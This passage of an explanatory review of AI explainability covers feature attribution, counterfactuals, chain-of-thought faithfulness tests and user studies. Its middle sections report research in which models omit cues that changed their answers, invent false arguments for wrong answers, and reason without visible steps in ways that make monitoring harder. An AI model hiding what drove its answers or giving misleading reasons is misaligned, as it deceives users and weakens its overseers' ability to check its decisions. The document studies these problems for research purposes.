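Sarpong and Commey think it is usually a mistake to ask which method is right, because the methods compute different quantities. The loan example supports them, since a clean record is worth 2 points as an average over orders and 3 points as the loss from removing it, and both numbers are true of the same model. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they propose a checklist for reporting those assumptions. The checklist would help a data scientist but would hardly help an applicant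 who sees only a bar chart. Methods can also conflict because of random variation or unrealistic inputs, not just different assumptions.

### Which counterfactual to show

Counterfactuals have a similar problem, because many can be valid at once. For the approved applicant, "without a steady income you would have been refused" and "without a clean record you would have been refused" are both true, and each changes one fact. The number of valid counterfactuals grows quickly as features are added. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) shows ten algorithms giving widely different answers for one person in an Australian credit dataset. One reason, according to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), is that practical algorithms search around the input until they reach some nearby point with a different outcome, rather than finding the smallest change.

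*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) reports that no single method is best, and favours running several and offering a varied selection. This gives applicants more options but also reveals more about the model. Martens and colleagues point out that even one counterfactual can disclose a bank's income threshold, and Barocas and colleagues warn that enough counterfactuals would expose the whole model.

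A lender that shows only one explanation of a decision can choose the one that suits it. Hinns and colleagues imagine a woman of 30 with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The lender's software would have approved her if she had earned €3,000 more and been male. It would also have approved her if she had earned €1,000 more, had a permanent job and been a year older. The explanation that mentions gender is better by the number of changes, since it changes two features instead of three, but the other is slightly better by the total size of the changes (1.025 against 1.044). The lender can look at both results and then announce that it uses whichever measure hides the role of gender.

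In experiments by Hinns and colleagues, auditors had trouble spotting selectively chosen explanations even with full access to the procedure, because honest explanations already varied so much that the selected ones didn't stand out. The researchers therefore recommend fixing the procedure in advance instead of relying on auditors to detect abuse.

### Advice the applicant can't follow

"A clean record would have led to approval" is accurate, but nobody can undo a missed payment. The applicant can only keep paying on time and wait, and may have lost the steady income by then. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) summarises the general objection that a counterfactual gives people a target but doesn't show them how to reach it.

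One action can change several of the features a model uses. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a bank that considers income and length of employment when deciding on loans. An applicant who learns that a higher income would be enough may take a better-paid job, which resets their length of employment, and the bank may refuse again. An applicant who stays and waits for a raise may need a smaller one than the explanation stated, because their length of employment grows in the meantime. To give sound advice, the bank would need to know how these features affect each other in the world, and the model's inputs and outputs don't contain that information.

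Some features are ones a person can't change. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) uses the example of a job applicant who would have got an interview if they had been three years younger. This is useless as advice, but Freiesleben and König observe that it could be a good reason to contest the decision. Software that leaves age out of its counterfactuals to keep them practical would also leave out this evidence of discrimination.

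Other advice is possible for some people but not others. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) adds that a person may be able to make either of two changes but not both. Someone who could work longer hours to earn more, or study to qualify for a better job, may not have time for both.

### From application forms to prompts

Many people can use a language model only by sending it text and reading the reply, so explanation methods that need only this access are attractive. But a prompt has no fixed list of features, and a reply isn't a single number.

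Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, adapts LIME to these conditions. The software changes the wording of a prompt many times and collects the model's replies. It measures how far the replies moved from the original ones using the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another. It then fits a weighted sum to estimate how much each word contributed to the shift, giving more weight to prompts closer to the original. Dehghani tested this on GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 and image editors. With the instruction "Transform the weather to make it snowing", altered prompts that kept "snowing" produced snowy scenes and those without it didn't.

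Words in a sentence interact much more than the facts on an application form. If a prompt states that an applicant "has never missed a payment", deleting "never" turns a clean record into a bad one, and deleting "missed" leaves something close to nonsense. A weighted sum has to represent both effects with one score per word. Dehghani describes the scores as aligned with human judgement, which makes them plausible but not necessarily faithful. Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute, because even a 20-word prompt has over a million combinations of words, each of which needs at least one reply.

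*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that altering inputs can produce a faithful explanation of a language model but is not guaranteed to, because ordinary training only rewards good predictions. It makes the same argument about methods that trace an output to particular training examples, which are the closest equivalent for language models to showing a similar past applicant.

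Counterfactuals carry over more easily, since anyone can edit a prompt and run it again. Karvonen and colleagues did this when they renamed the inputs of the randomNum function. But a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a user who changes one word and gets one new answer may just be seeing that variation.

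## Do a model's written reasons reflect how it decided?

Applicants can read a written reason without knowing what a Shapley value is, and they don't have to submit altered applications to get one. Whether the reason is faithful depends on how developers trained the system that wrote it, and on whether the text played any part in the decision.

### Systems trained to write reasons

The bird system by Hendricks and colleagues, which produced the sentence about the grebe's red eye, learned to write from 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Each photograph came with five sentences people had written to describe the bird. In one part of the training, the system received a photograph and its species and had to predict a human sentence word by word. This kept its sentences close to what the photographs showed. But a sentence such as "This is a white bird with grey wings" can be accurate and still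 fit several species.

The researchers therefore added a reward for setting the species apart. The system writes a sentence, w, and a separate program reads only that sentence and guesses the species. The reward is p(C|w), the probability that the program gives to the correct species, C. Overall, training minimises

L − λ × E[p(C|w)],

where L measures how badly the system predicts the human sentences, E is an average over the sentences it might write, and λ sets how much the reward counts. Suppose the program gives the Western Grebe a probability of 0.02 after reading "a large bird with a white neck" and 0.3 after reading "a large bird with a white neck and a red eye". The longer sentence then earns 15 times the reward.

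This formula does not depend on how the classifier recognised the bird. Even if the classifier relied on the water, "It is floating on a lake" would score very low, because many birds float on lakes. Training can therefore improve the system's descriptions of grebes while making them less faithful to how the classifier decided.

The people who wrote those sentences were describing birds, not giving reasons. Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2016) collected reasons in *Attentive Explanations*. They showed people photographs of 397 activities, told them the activity, and had them complete the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because". They also collected people's reasons for answers to questions about photographs. For example, when the question was whether the people in the picture could arrest someone, the answer was yes because "they are Vancouver police".

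The writers already had the answer and were explaining the photograph, not how a model decided. A model that learns to imitate them learns to find support for an answer it has already chosen. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the text their model generates may not reflect how it decided.

Their model also shows which parts of the image it relied on. It divides the image into a 14 by 14 grid and gives each cell a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. It multiplies each cell's features by the cell's weight and chooses an answer from the sum. A cell with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing, so a map of the weights is a way to inspect how the model chose its answer. To write the reason, the model computes a new set of weights, which gives a second map.

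For one photograph of a skier, the first map concentrated on the skis and legs, while the second highlighted other things the sentence mentioned. Someone who sees both maps can notice the mismatch, which they couldn't do from the sentence alone. But nothing in the training required the maps to agree, and the researchers scored them by how well they matched the regions that people had outlined as evidence, which measures only how plausible the maps are.

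### Reasons before and after the answer

A language model can write its own reasons, but whether they could have affected its decision depends on when it writes them. Suppose the bank's language model replies "refuse" and a loan officer then asks why. The model writes its explanation after the refusal, so the explanation can't have caused it. As Sarkar warned, the explanation may just be a likely continuation of the conversation.

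A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it can influence the answer but doesn't have to. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) add in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that reasoning that had no influence could still be accurate.

Developers have since used reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought and then a separate reply. If the reply includes a reason, it can differ from the reasoning in the chain of thought.

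### Adding a cue

Researchers don't know everything that causes a model's answer, but they can add a cause of their own and check whether the reasoning mentions it. The usual test has four steps:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, for example B.
2. Ask the same question with a cue that points to another option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D."
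3. Keep only the questions on which the model switches to D, because there the cue probably changed the answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning on those questions mentions the cue.

If the cue switches 40 answers out of 100 and the reasoning mentions it in 10 of those 40 cases, the model scores 25%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert or worked examples whose correct options followed a pattern. The cues systematically shifted the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning didn't mention them.

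Reasoning models, which came later, write much longer texts but still often leave out cues that change their answers. In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six types of cue. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The texts that left out the cue were longer than the ones that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

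In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a cue pointed to. The models learned to follow the cues, but Young reports that this appeared in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, adds that the models often made up false arguments for the wrong answers. This is worse than leaving out the cue, because a reader who accepts the argument is misled about the subject as well as the model.

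Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and the same types of cue. The cues changed 10,276 answers. The written reasoning mentioned the cue least often for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash (39.7% of cases) and most often for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (89.9%). A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. Reasoning text therefore need not leave out the cue, although even the best of these models left it out in about one case in ten.

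The scores also depend on the type of cue, so a single figure for how faithful a model is would hide large differences. Across all 12 models, the reasoning mentioned the cue in 53.9% of cases where a user had suggested the answer, but in only 35.5% of cases for the least-mentioned type of cue. Young cites another experiment, on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

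The figures also depend on the scoring method. Young had earlier scored the same 10,276 cases with three automatic methods, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. When the cue was a user's suggested answer, some of the methods agreed barely more than chance would predict on which texts acknowledged it. These scoring differences are too small to explain the gap between the best and worst models, but they could account for a five-point difference between two models.

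In Young's keyword count, words that referred to the cue appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the replies. Young suggests that the models recognise the cue's influence and suppress it in their replies. The gap may also arise because replies are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a loan officer who reads only the reply would usually not find out about the cue.

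### Influence that passes through the text

The cue test counts a text as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the cue. Zaman and Srivastava dispute this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), arguing that a cue can shape the written steps without appearing in them. The Stanford professor example comes from the same paper.

Suppose a loan applicant's file includes a note that the branch manager favours a refusal. The note leads the model to write three sentences about the applicant's two missed payments and barely mention the good income, and the model then refuses the loan. If it would have approved the loan without those three sentences, they led to the refusal. The written reasons are accurate about the last part of the process but leave out the note that started it.

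Exame reports that, for some models, more than half of the texts that failed the cue test passed other measures of faithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava tested small models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, so the share may differ for the large models that people mostly use. Still, a score of 25% doesn't mean that the other 75% of the texts had nothing to do with the answer. This is less reassuring for the applicant, who would want to know about the manager's note in particular.

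They also point out an error in the other direction. A model may mention the professor only at the end, when it compares its answer with the suggestion. A keyword search would count this as an acknowledgement even if the cue had no effect on the reasoning, so they had a language model judge the texts.

*Thought Branches* (2025) describes a way to find where an unmentioned cue takes effect. Researchers cut the reasoning off after a given sentence, have the model continue from there many times, and record how often it reaches each answer. They repeat this at other sentences. If the share of continuations ending in a refusal climbed steadily from 30% to 90% over ten sentences, the cue would have acted as a slight bias that accumulated. If the share jumped after one sentence about missed payments, that sentence would be the place to look for the cue's effect.

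In all of these tests, researchers chose and added a cause. The tests can show whether a text leaves out that cause, but not whether it leaves out others. Young also cites work that found unfaithful reasoning in ordinary use, where nobody had planted a cue.

### Cutting and editing the reasoning

Researchers can also test whether the written reasoning affects the answer. Lanham and colleagues tested this on a model with 175 billion weights, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's reasoning averaged four sentences.

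The researchers began by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and making the model answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer with no reasoning as with all of it, the reasoning probably didn't produce that answer. The full reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems.

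The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. In one problem, 30% of an imaginary people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied 0.3 by 0.24 to get 7.2%. The researchers changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20% and let it continue. It calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. The model had evidently used the altered sentence, since the question still contained the correct figure.

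An unchanged answer is harder to interpret when researchers insert a mistake into a model's reasoning than when they cut the reasoning short. The model may have ignored its reasoning, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it in later steps. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a newer version of the test that removes every step after the corrupted one, so the model has no later text in which to correct it. The researchers also track the model's internal states to distinguish a real breakdown in the reasoning from a superficial change in the output.

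Lanham and colleagues ran two more tests to find out what the text contributes. First, they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, to see whether a model benefits only from the extra computation that each added word allows, whatever the words are. Accuracy didn't improve, so extra computation alone didn't help this model. Then they had another model paraphrase the reasoning, in case the original choice of words contained hidden information. Accuracy stayed similar, which suggests that the model relied on the ordinary meaning of the text.

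These tests measure something different from the cue test, and the same text can pass one and fail the other. In the manager's note example, cutting the sentences about missed payments would change the decision, so the text would pass the editing test. It would fail the cue test because it never mentions the note. An auditor who used only one of these tests could draw the wrong conclusion.

Developers have some influence over how well a model's written reasons reflect how it decided. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), researchers had a model split a question into smaller ones and answer those first. Corrupting this reasoning changed the model's final answers much more often than corrupting an ordinary chain of thought did. Young describes a stricter approach in which the model translates the question into computer code and running the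 code produces the answer. The bank could have its model write a formula for affordability and let a calculator apply it. Anyone could then see how the formula led to the decision, though not why the model wrote that formula. The approach also fails for questions that nobody can turn into code, such as whether an applicant's business plan is sensible.

### Solving problems without visible reasoning

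Lanham and colleagues found that the model relied heavily on its written reasoning for algebra problems, where it got 28% right without reasoning and 43% with it. On the easiest science questions, it got 96% right either way, and its answers barely depended on the reasoning. Larger and more capable models also tended to produce less faithful reasoning. The researchers suggest that a model depends more on its written reasoning when it can't do the task without it.

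The pattern has exceptions. On a set of logic questions, written reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the answers depended on it more than in any other set except the algebra. But if the general idea is right, models should rely on written reasoning less as they become able to do more without it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests new models before release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

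凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press report on these findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved problems that would take a student who is good at competition mathematics an estimated 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested before could solve only problems that would take such a student up to an estimated 6 minutes in this way.

In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues found that models reason better without written steps when their initial training has made them better at predicting text. Some changes to a model's design have the same effect. draganover's LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence for the link with text prediction. It also mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer,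 a design that can send activations through the same layers several times, allowing more computation before the model produces a word.

Developers want initial training to improve text prediction, so they are unlikely to give that up for more readable reasoning. Wang and colleagues also found that later stages of training can make models better at controlling the content of their reasoning text. They call both abilities imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, but expect monitoring to become harder as models improve.

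A model that can work without written reasoning may still use the reasoning it writes, just as an accountant who can add a column of figures mentally may still use the total on the page. But readers have one less reason to trust the text, because they can no longer assume that the model needed it.

### When the model needs the text

The best argument for reading a chain of thought is that a model can't do some tasks without writing down its working, so for those tasks the working must be somewhere in the text. Guan, Wang and colleagues report in *Monitoring Monitorability* that reading the reasoning of current models has been an effective way to detect misbehaviour, and that longer reasoning is generally more informative. They made these measurements before the findings of late 2026, and already warned that further training and larger models could undermine the method.

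This argument doesn't require complete faithfulness. Someone who wants to catch a model cheating on a programming task only needs the model's written reasons to contain signs of cheating when it cheats, even if they leave out a great deal about how it chose its code.

This helps less when a decision takes little working. A current model can probably assess a loan application with two relevant facts easily without writing anything, although estimates for competition mathematics don't apply directly to loans. Even when a model needs to write out its working, people may not be able to read it. Young cites research showing that models can encode reasoning in text in a way people can't interpret. The paraphrasing test found no sign of this, but it covered only a model from 2023.

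Even when a model's written reasoning is readable and essential to the process that produces its answer, it can reveal little about what influenced that answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) replaces the split between necessary and unnecessary text with several levels of necessity. It also separates questions about process, such as whether a model used a certain theorem, from questions about influence, or why the model gave the answer it did.

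Suppose the bank asks its model whether an applicant with an irregular income and several debts could repay a loan over 25 years. The calculation runs to hundreds of lines, so the model has to write it out. Near the beginning, the model puts the applicant's yearly risk of losing their job at 10%. It chose this figure because of the applicant's postcode, and it could do so without writing out any reasoning. An auditor could check every line of the arithmetic, confirm that the decision depends on all of it, and still not learn that the same applicant would have got 4% at another address. To find that out, the auditor would have to change the address and run the model again.

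## Do explanations help people predict what a model will do?

The bank's auditor had to change an address and run the model again because the written reasons didn't show what a different address would do. A better explanation would have let the auditor predict the result. Researchers test whether explanations help people predict a model's output on new inputs (forward simulation) or on altered versions of an input they have already seen (counterfactual simulation). Such experiments are scarce, and Röber and colleagues cite a count in which only 7% of papers proposing a method for counterfactual explanations included any test with users.

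### The first controlled experiments

In 2020, Hase and Bansal ran what they describe as the first experiments to isolate the effect of explanations on people's predictions. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model judged whether a film review was positive, and another used census data to predict whether a person earned over $50,000. The students worked with one of five kinds of explanation: LIME scores, rules, similar examples, a series of small edits that changed the output, or a combination of all four.

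In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples again, this time with explanations, and repeated their predictions for the same new inputs. They couldn't look at the examples while predicting.

Before seeing explanations, the students predicted the model's output correctly about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on census data. LIME raised their accuracy on census data by 11 percentage points. Showing students similar examples raised their accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points. No other improvement was clear, and these two are less certain than they look because the researchers made 20 overlapping comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one positive result among that many.

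The estimates were too imprecise to show that the other explanations were useless. LIME's estimated gain on reviews was 1 point, but the data were compatible with anything from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 11.

In one failed case, the explanations left out what readers needed to predict the model's rating. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. It rated an altered version, which began "A teary film" and ended "vibrant with devoid events", as negative. According to the rule-based explanation, the word "bittersweet" alone was enough for a positive rating, but the explanation didn't cover what would happen without that word. LIME gave tiny scores to all five words it listed, so its explanation gave no sign that changing three of them would matter. After seeing explanations, the students got only 7 of 13 predictions right.

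A year later, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reported a much larger experiment, which tested feature attribution methods on 1,150 people in three realistic scenarios. How much a method helped people varied widely between scenarios. According to Baer and colleagues, the experiment found no clear link between how well people predicted and the usual computed measures of faithfulness, and on some datasets people did worse with the methods that scored as more faithful.

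That result is awkward for a field that mostly ranks its methods by such scores. But the methods also differed in other ways. For example, a more faithful heatmap may be more cluttered. People can also often guess the answer from the photograph, however bad the heatmap is.

### How faithful does a heatmap have to be?

Baer and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of faithfulness, so they simulated an AI whose rule they knew and drew the heatmaps themselves. Each of their 200 participants saw a series of wavy lines, each made of random ups and downs plus one added peak or valley. The simulated AI answered A if the added shape was a peak and B if it was a valley. The random peaks and valleys were about the same size as the added one, so participants couldn't easily find it on their own. Like Chen and colleagues' alien sorting news articles, participants had no knowledge of the subject to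 rely on.

The heatmap highlighted one stretch of the line, which matched the bump exactly in the fully correct version. In the other versions, the researchers shifted the highlighting sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the bump. Each person saw only one version. They practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's answer after each guess, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time on average.

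| Overlap between heatmap and bump | Average accuracy | People who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People did clearly worse with 70% or 55% overlap than with a perfect heatmap. Going from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, probably because accuracy was already close to chance. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, since the true effect of reducing overlap to 85% could be anything from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 2. There may be a threshold below which a heatmap stops being useful, but the experiment only narrows it to between 70% and 100%.

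With perfect heatmaps, 23 of the 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly, while many of the others were close to guessing. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15. Less faithful heatmaps therefore lowered the average by reducing the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI at all, rather than by making everyone slightly worse.

Faithfulness wasn't enough on its own, because even a perfect heatmap only showed people where to look. They still had to notice that peaks went with A and valleys with B. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across the four groups described only the highlighting, so some apparently never looked at the line underneath. Of the 23 people who predicted well with perfect heatmaps, only 12 could state the rule. Nine described a different pattern and two described none, although a pattern in a wavy line is hard to put into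 words.

No group worked without a heatmap, so it isn't clear whether the 70% version merely failed to help or drew people's attention away from the bump. Real methods also make errors other than shifting the heatmap sideways. A developer whose heatmaps score 85% on a computed measure of faithfulness can't assume that people would do as well with them as the 85% group did.

### Adding up the bars

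*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) examined why people fail to predict a model's outputs even when an explanation contains the information they need. It asked 20 students to think aloud while making predictions, and then tested 335 people online. The models classified wines, forests and people's incomes, using five attributes for each. Some participants got no explanation. Others got signed bars, which showed how strongly each attribute pushed towards one output or the other. A third group got unsigned bars, which showed how strongly each attribute supported an output but not which one.

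Suppose the bank's model approves an applicant with a good income and one missed payment. With signed bars, a reader sees a long bar towards approval for income and a short one towards refusal for the missed payment, and can add them up. With unsigned bars, the reader sees a long bar for income but has to know whether this income counts for or against the applicant.

Everybody who thought aloud with signed bars added them up, often looking only at the longest. With unsigned bars, people used several strategies:

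- **Adding up from memory.** They guessed from earlier cases which way each attribute pushed and then summed the bars. This worked best.
- **Matching on the important attributes.** They looked at the attributes with the longest bars and tried to recall a past case with similar values. This worked fairly well for incomes but badly for wines.
- **Matching on the bars alone.** One student reasoned that if acidity ("Vinegar Taint") had a longer bar than alcohol, the wine must be type 1. This ignores the attributes' values. In the loan example, income can have a long bar because it is high and led to approval, or because it is low and led to refusal.
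- **Ignoring the bars.** They picked a few attributes that seemed to matter in general and used those for every case. Some had tried the explanation first and given up when it seemed to lead them to wrong answers.

The researchers estimated how common each strategy was by simulating it and checking which simulation best matched each person's answers. When people saw unsigned bars, 22% to 35% of sessions, depending on the dataset, best matched a strategy of ignoring the bars, while only 3% to 7% best matched one of using the bars alone. Random guessing was the best match for about 14% of participants. These strategies are inferred from people's answers, and many of the differences in accuracy between them were too small to be reliable. Still, the results suggest that ignoring an explanation is a more common problem than misreading one.

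The accuracy figures at first seem to settle which bars are better:

| Model's subject | No explanation | Unsigned bars | Signed bars | Signed bars, then removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 68.4% | 80.1% | 85.8% | 79.7% |
| Forests | 58.0% | 61.7% | 94.7% | 56.6% |
| Wines | 61.3% | 65.4% | 83.8% | 66.7% |

However, people could see the signed bars for the case they were predicting, and those bars nearly add up to the model's output. The last column better measures what people learned, because it shows how the same people did on cases without bars. On forests, their accuracy fell from 94.7% to 56.6%, about the same as for people who had never seen an explanation.

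Bin Rawshan and colleagues report lasting benefits as a general trend, but their detailed results include only one reliable gain that lasted after the bars were removed. It was on wines, among people who had trained with the unsigned bars (69.1%). People who had trained with signed bars didn't then significantly outperform the group without explanations on any of the three datasets. One result out of six is weak evidence that people learn more when the explanation leaves them some work to do.

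### Rules are easier to read than to remember

An explanation of the whole model can help with later cases only if people remember it or can look it up. In *Rules or Weights?*, the same researchers (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) gave 340 people either a small decision tree or a list of weights that approximated a model. The study used two models, one that classified wines and one that classified mushrooms. Participants made some predictions with the explanation in view and others without it.

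People with the tree got 78.7% right on mushrooms when they could see it and 63.9% when they couldn't. On wines, they got 74.8% and 63.9%. People with weights did about equally well whether or not they could see them. They may have remembered something simple, such as that more alcohol suggests type 2, whereas a tree is hard to use without its exact thresholds. Some of Hase and Bansal's students also complained that they couldn't remember what they had learned from the examples.

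Neither trees nor weights were better overall. When people could see the explanation, they did better with the tree on mushrooms (78.7% against 65.6%), where the attributes combined in ways that a weighted sum represents badly. Working from memory, they did better with weights on wines (72.3% against 63.9%). These differences may explain why earlier comparisons of rules and weights had conflicting results.

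The participants then had to change one attribute so that the model's output would change. This is the version of counterfactual simulation that Doshi-Velez and Kim first proposed, and people found it much harder. On wines, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with the tree. They had to reason backwards from the output they wanted, and some seem to have repeated a change they had made before. Someone refused a loan faces the same task when working out what to change, so good results on forward simulation may be weak evidence that an explanation would help them.

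Both studies probably make explanations look easier to use than they are, because the researchers excluded people who failed a short check on whether they could read the display. The check removed 165 people from the first study and 300 people, nearly half of those who tried, from the second.

### Better estimates without better predictions

A counterfactual explanation gives people the answer to that harder task for one case. Röber and colleagues tested whether it also helps them with other cases. They had 236 people estimate Dutch house prices with a model's help. One group got only the model's prediction. The other groups also got SHAP scores, a single counterfactual, or a counterfactual with a range for each feature. The counterfactuals described how a house would have to differ for the model to value it at €50,000 less.

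For the first 20 houses, participants saw the model's prediction, plus an explanation if their group received one, and estimated the true price. People shown ranges came significantly closer to the true price than people shown no explanation. People shown single counterfactuals also came closer on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The paper presents this as better understanding of the model, but that doesn't follow from the results. The task measured how close people came to the true price while they could see the model's prediction, so someone could improve just by staying closer to the prediction, without learning anything about how the model values houses. The paper also calls ranges clearly superior to the other types of explanation, but the types didn't differ significantly from one another.

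In a more direct test, participants guessed the model's prediction for each of the next 20 houses before seeing it or any explanation. After each guess, they saw the prediction and, in some groups, an explanation. No group guessed the model's predictions significantly better than any other. The explanations may have helped people interpret a prediction they could see, but there is no sign that people learned to anticipate the model's predictions.

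### Predicting a language model from its reasons

The methods tested so far explain models that sort inputs into categories or output a number. Researchers can test written explanations of language models in a similar way. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, for example, uses counterfactual simulation to compare a model's own explanations with feature attributions put into words.

Hong and Roth (2026) tested this with 28 volunteers in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* GPT-4 had answered 50 yes-or-no questions that require background knowledge, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" The volunteers saw a question and GPT-4's answer, and predicted how the model would answer a related question. They then saw its explanation and predicted again. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

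Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, while accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. The accuracy gain is fewer than 20 extra correct predictions out of about 700, which could easily be chance. The change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 6, depending on how the researchers had produced the related question. The largest gain came when they had added a relevant fact to the original question. When they had changed an assumption behind it, for example by replacing a king with a president, people got 36% right before the explanation and 40% after it, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

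The volunteers also wrote down how they made each prediction. The explanations helped when they stated a general criterion that applied to the new question. One explanation mentioned programmes that offer free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils, and a volunteer used this to predict the model's answer about whether pupils are guaranteed lunch. When the new question changed a condition that the explanation hadn't discussed, the volunteers didn't know what to expect.

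Some explanations made people's predictions worse. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. It persuaded a volunteer that the model would call police work dangerous, although the comparison didn't determine how the model would answer this new question. The volunteer then changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

Hong and Roth also had two AI models make the predictions, and the models benefited far more from explanations than people did. A chain of thought raised the weaker model's accuracy by 30.2 points and the stronger one's by 14.9. Reasons written after the answer raised accuracy by 31.5 and 15.6 points, respectively. The chain of thought therefore had no advantage over reasons that could not have influenced the answer. For prediction, a clearly stated criterion may matter more than whether the model wrote it before or after answering.

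These large gains don't show that people would benefit as much. On questions that both the AI and the volunteers answered, their predictions matched only about 60% of the time, and random guesses would match half the time. The researchers also asked the AI models to decide whether they could infer an answer at all, so some of the improvement may come from attempting more questions.

### Feeling able to predict

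Hong and Roth's volunteers became much more confident but not much more accurate. Some of that may come from answering the same question a second time, though other experiments have also found that confidence rises more than accuracy.

In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) measured both how predictable people think a system is and how well they can predict it. They developed a questionnaire with statements such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give". They also showed 200 people 20 restaurant reviews that a simple program had classified as positive or negative. The program gives each word a score and classifies a review as positive if the scores add up to more than zero. It makes systematic mistakes, such as classifying "Wasn't good..." as positive. Some participants saw the importance of each word as a heatmap, some as a bar chart, and others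 got no explanation. Everyone then predicted how the program would classify new sentences.

People who had seen heatmaps felt better able to predict the program than people who had seen bar charts, although both displays contained the same information. But neither the type of display nor having an explanation at all made a significant difference to how well people predicted. These explanations were completely faithful, because they came directly from the scores the program added up. However, like the unsigned bars in *CoAX*, they showed how much a word mattered but not whether it counted as positive or negative.

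The researchers added random noise to the word scores for some participants who got no explanations. These participants predicted the program much less accurately than people who saw the version without noise, but felt just as able to predict it.

Overall, there was almost no correlation (0.05) between how predictable people found the program and how well they predicted it. A more flexible analysis that also accounted for trust and other factors found that people who felt more able to predict the program were moderately more accurate, and that people who trusted it more were less accurate. The questionnaire may therefore capture something about understanding that a general question about trust would miss, but it can't replace testing how well people predict the program.

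The heatmap experiment with the wavy lines shows how much people's sense of understanding can differ from their accuracy. In the group with 55% overlap, average accuracy was barely better than chance, but 37% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With perfect heatmaps, 59% agreed. Baer and colleagues found that ratings and accuracy were related only in the group with perfect heatmaps, and even there mainly among people who predicted well. People who misunderstand an explanation usually can't tell, so their ratings are weak evidence of whether it worked.

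Schuff and colleagues suggest that the illusion of explanatory depth may be responsible. People tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work until they have to explain them in full. People can also underestimate what they have learned. The researchers describe a study in which university students learned more from active classes than from lectures but felt they had learned less, apparently because they mistook the extra effort for a lack of progress. If explanations work similarly, a company that chose among them by customer satisfaction might reject one that required more thought.

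### Inspection tools and their missing readers

Most of these experiments tested generated explanations. Gradient heatmaps have been tested with people more than any other tool for inspecting a model's internals, and the results aren't encouraging. Baer and colleagues describe a comparison of three kinds of heatmap for an image classifier, in which the best kind depended on whether they were judged by people's ratings, people's performance on tasks or computed scores.

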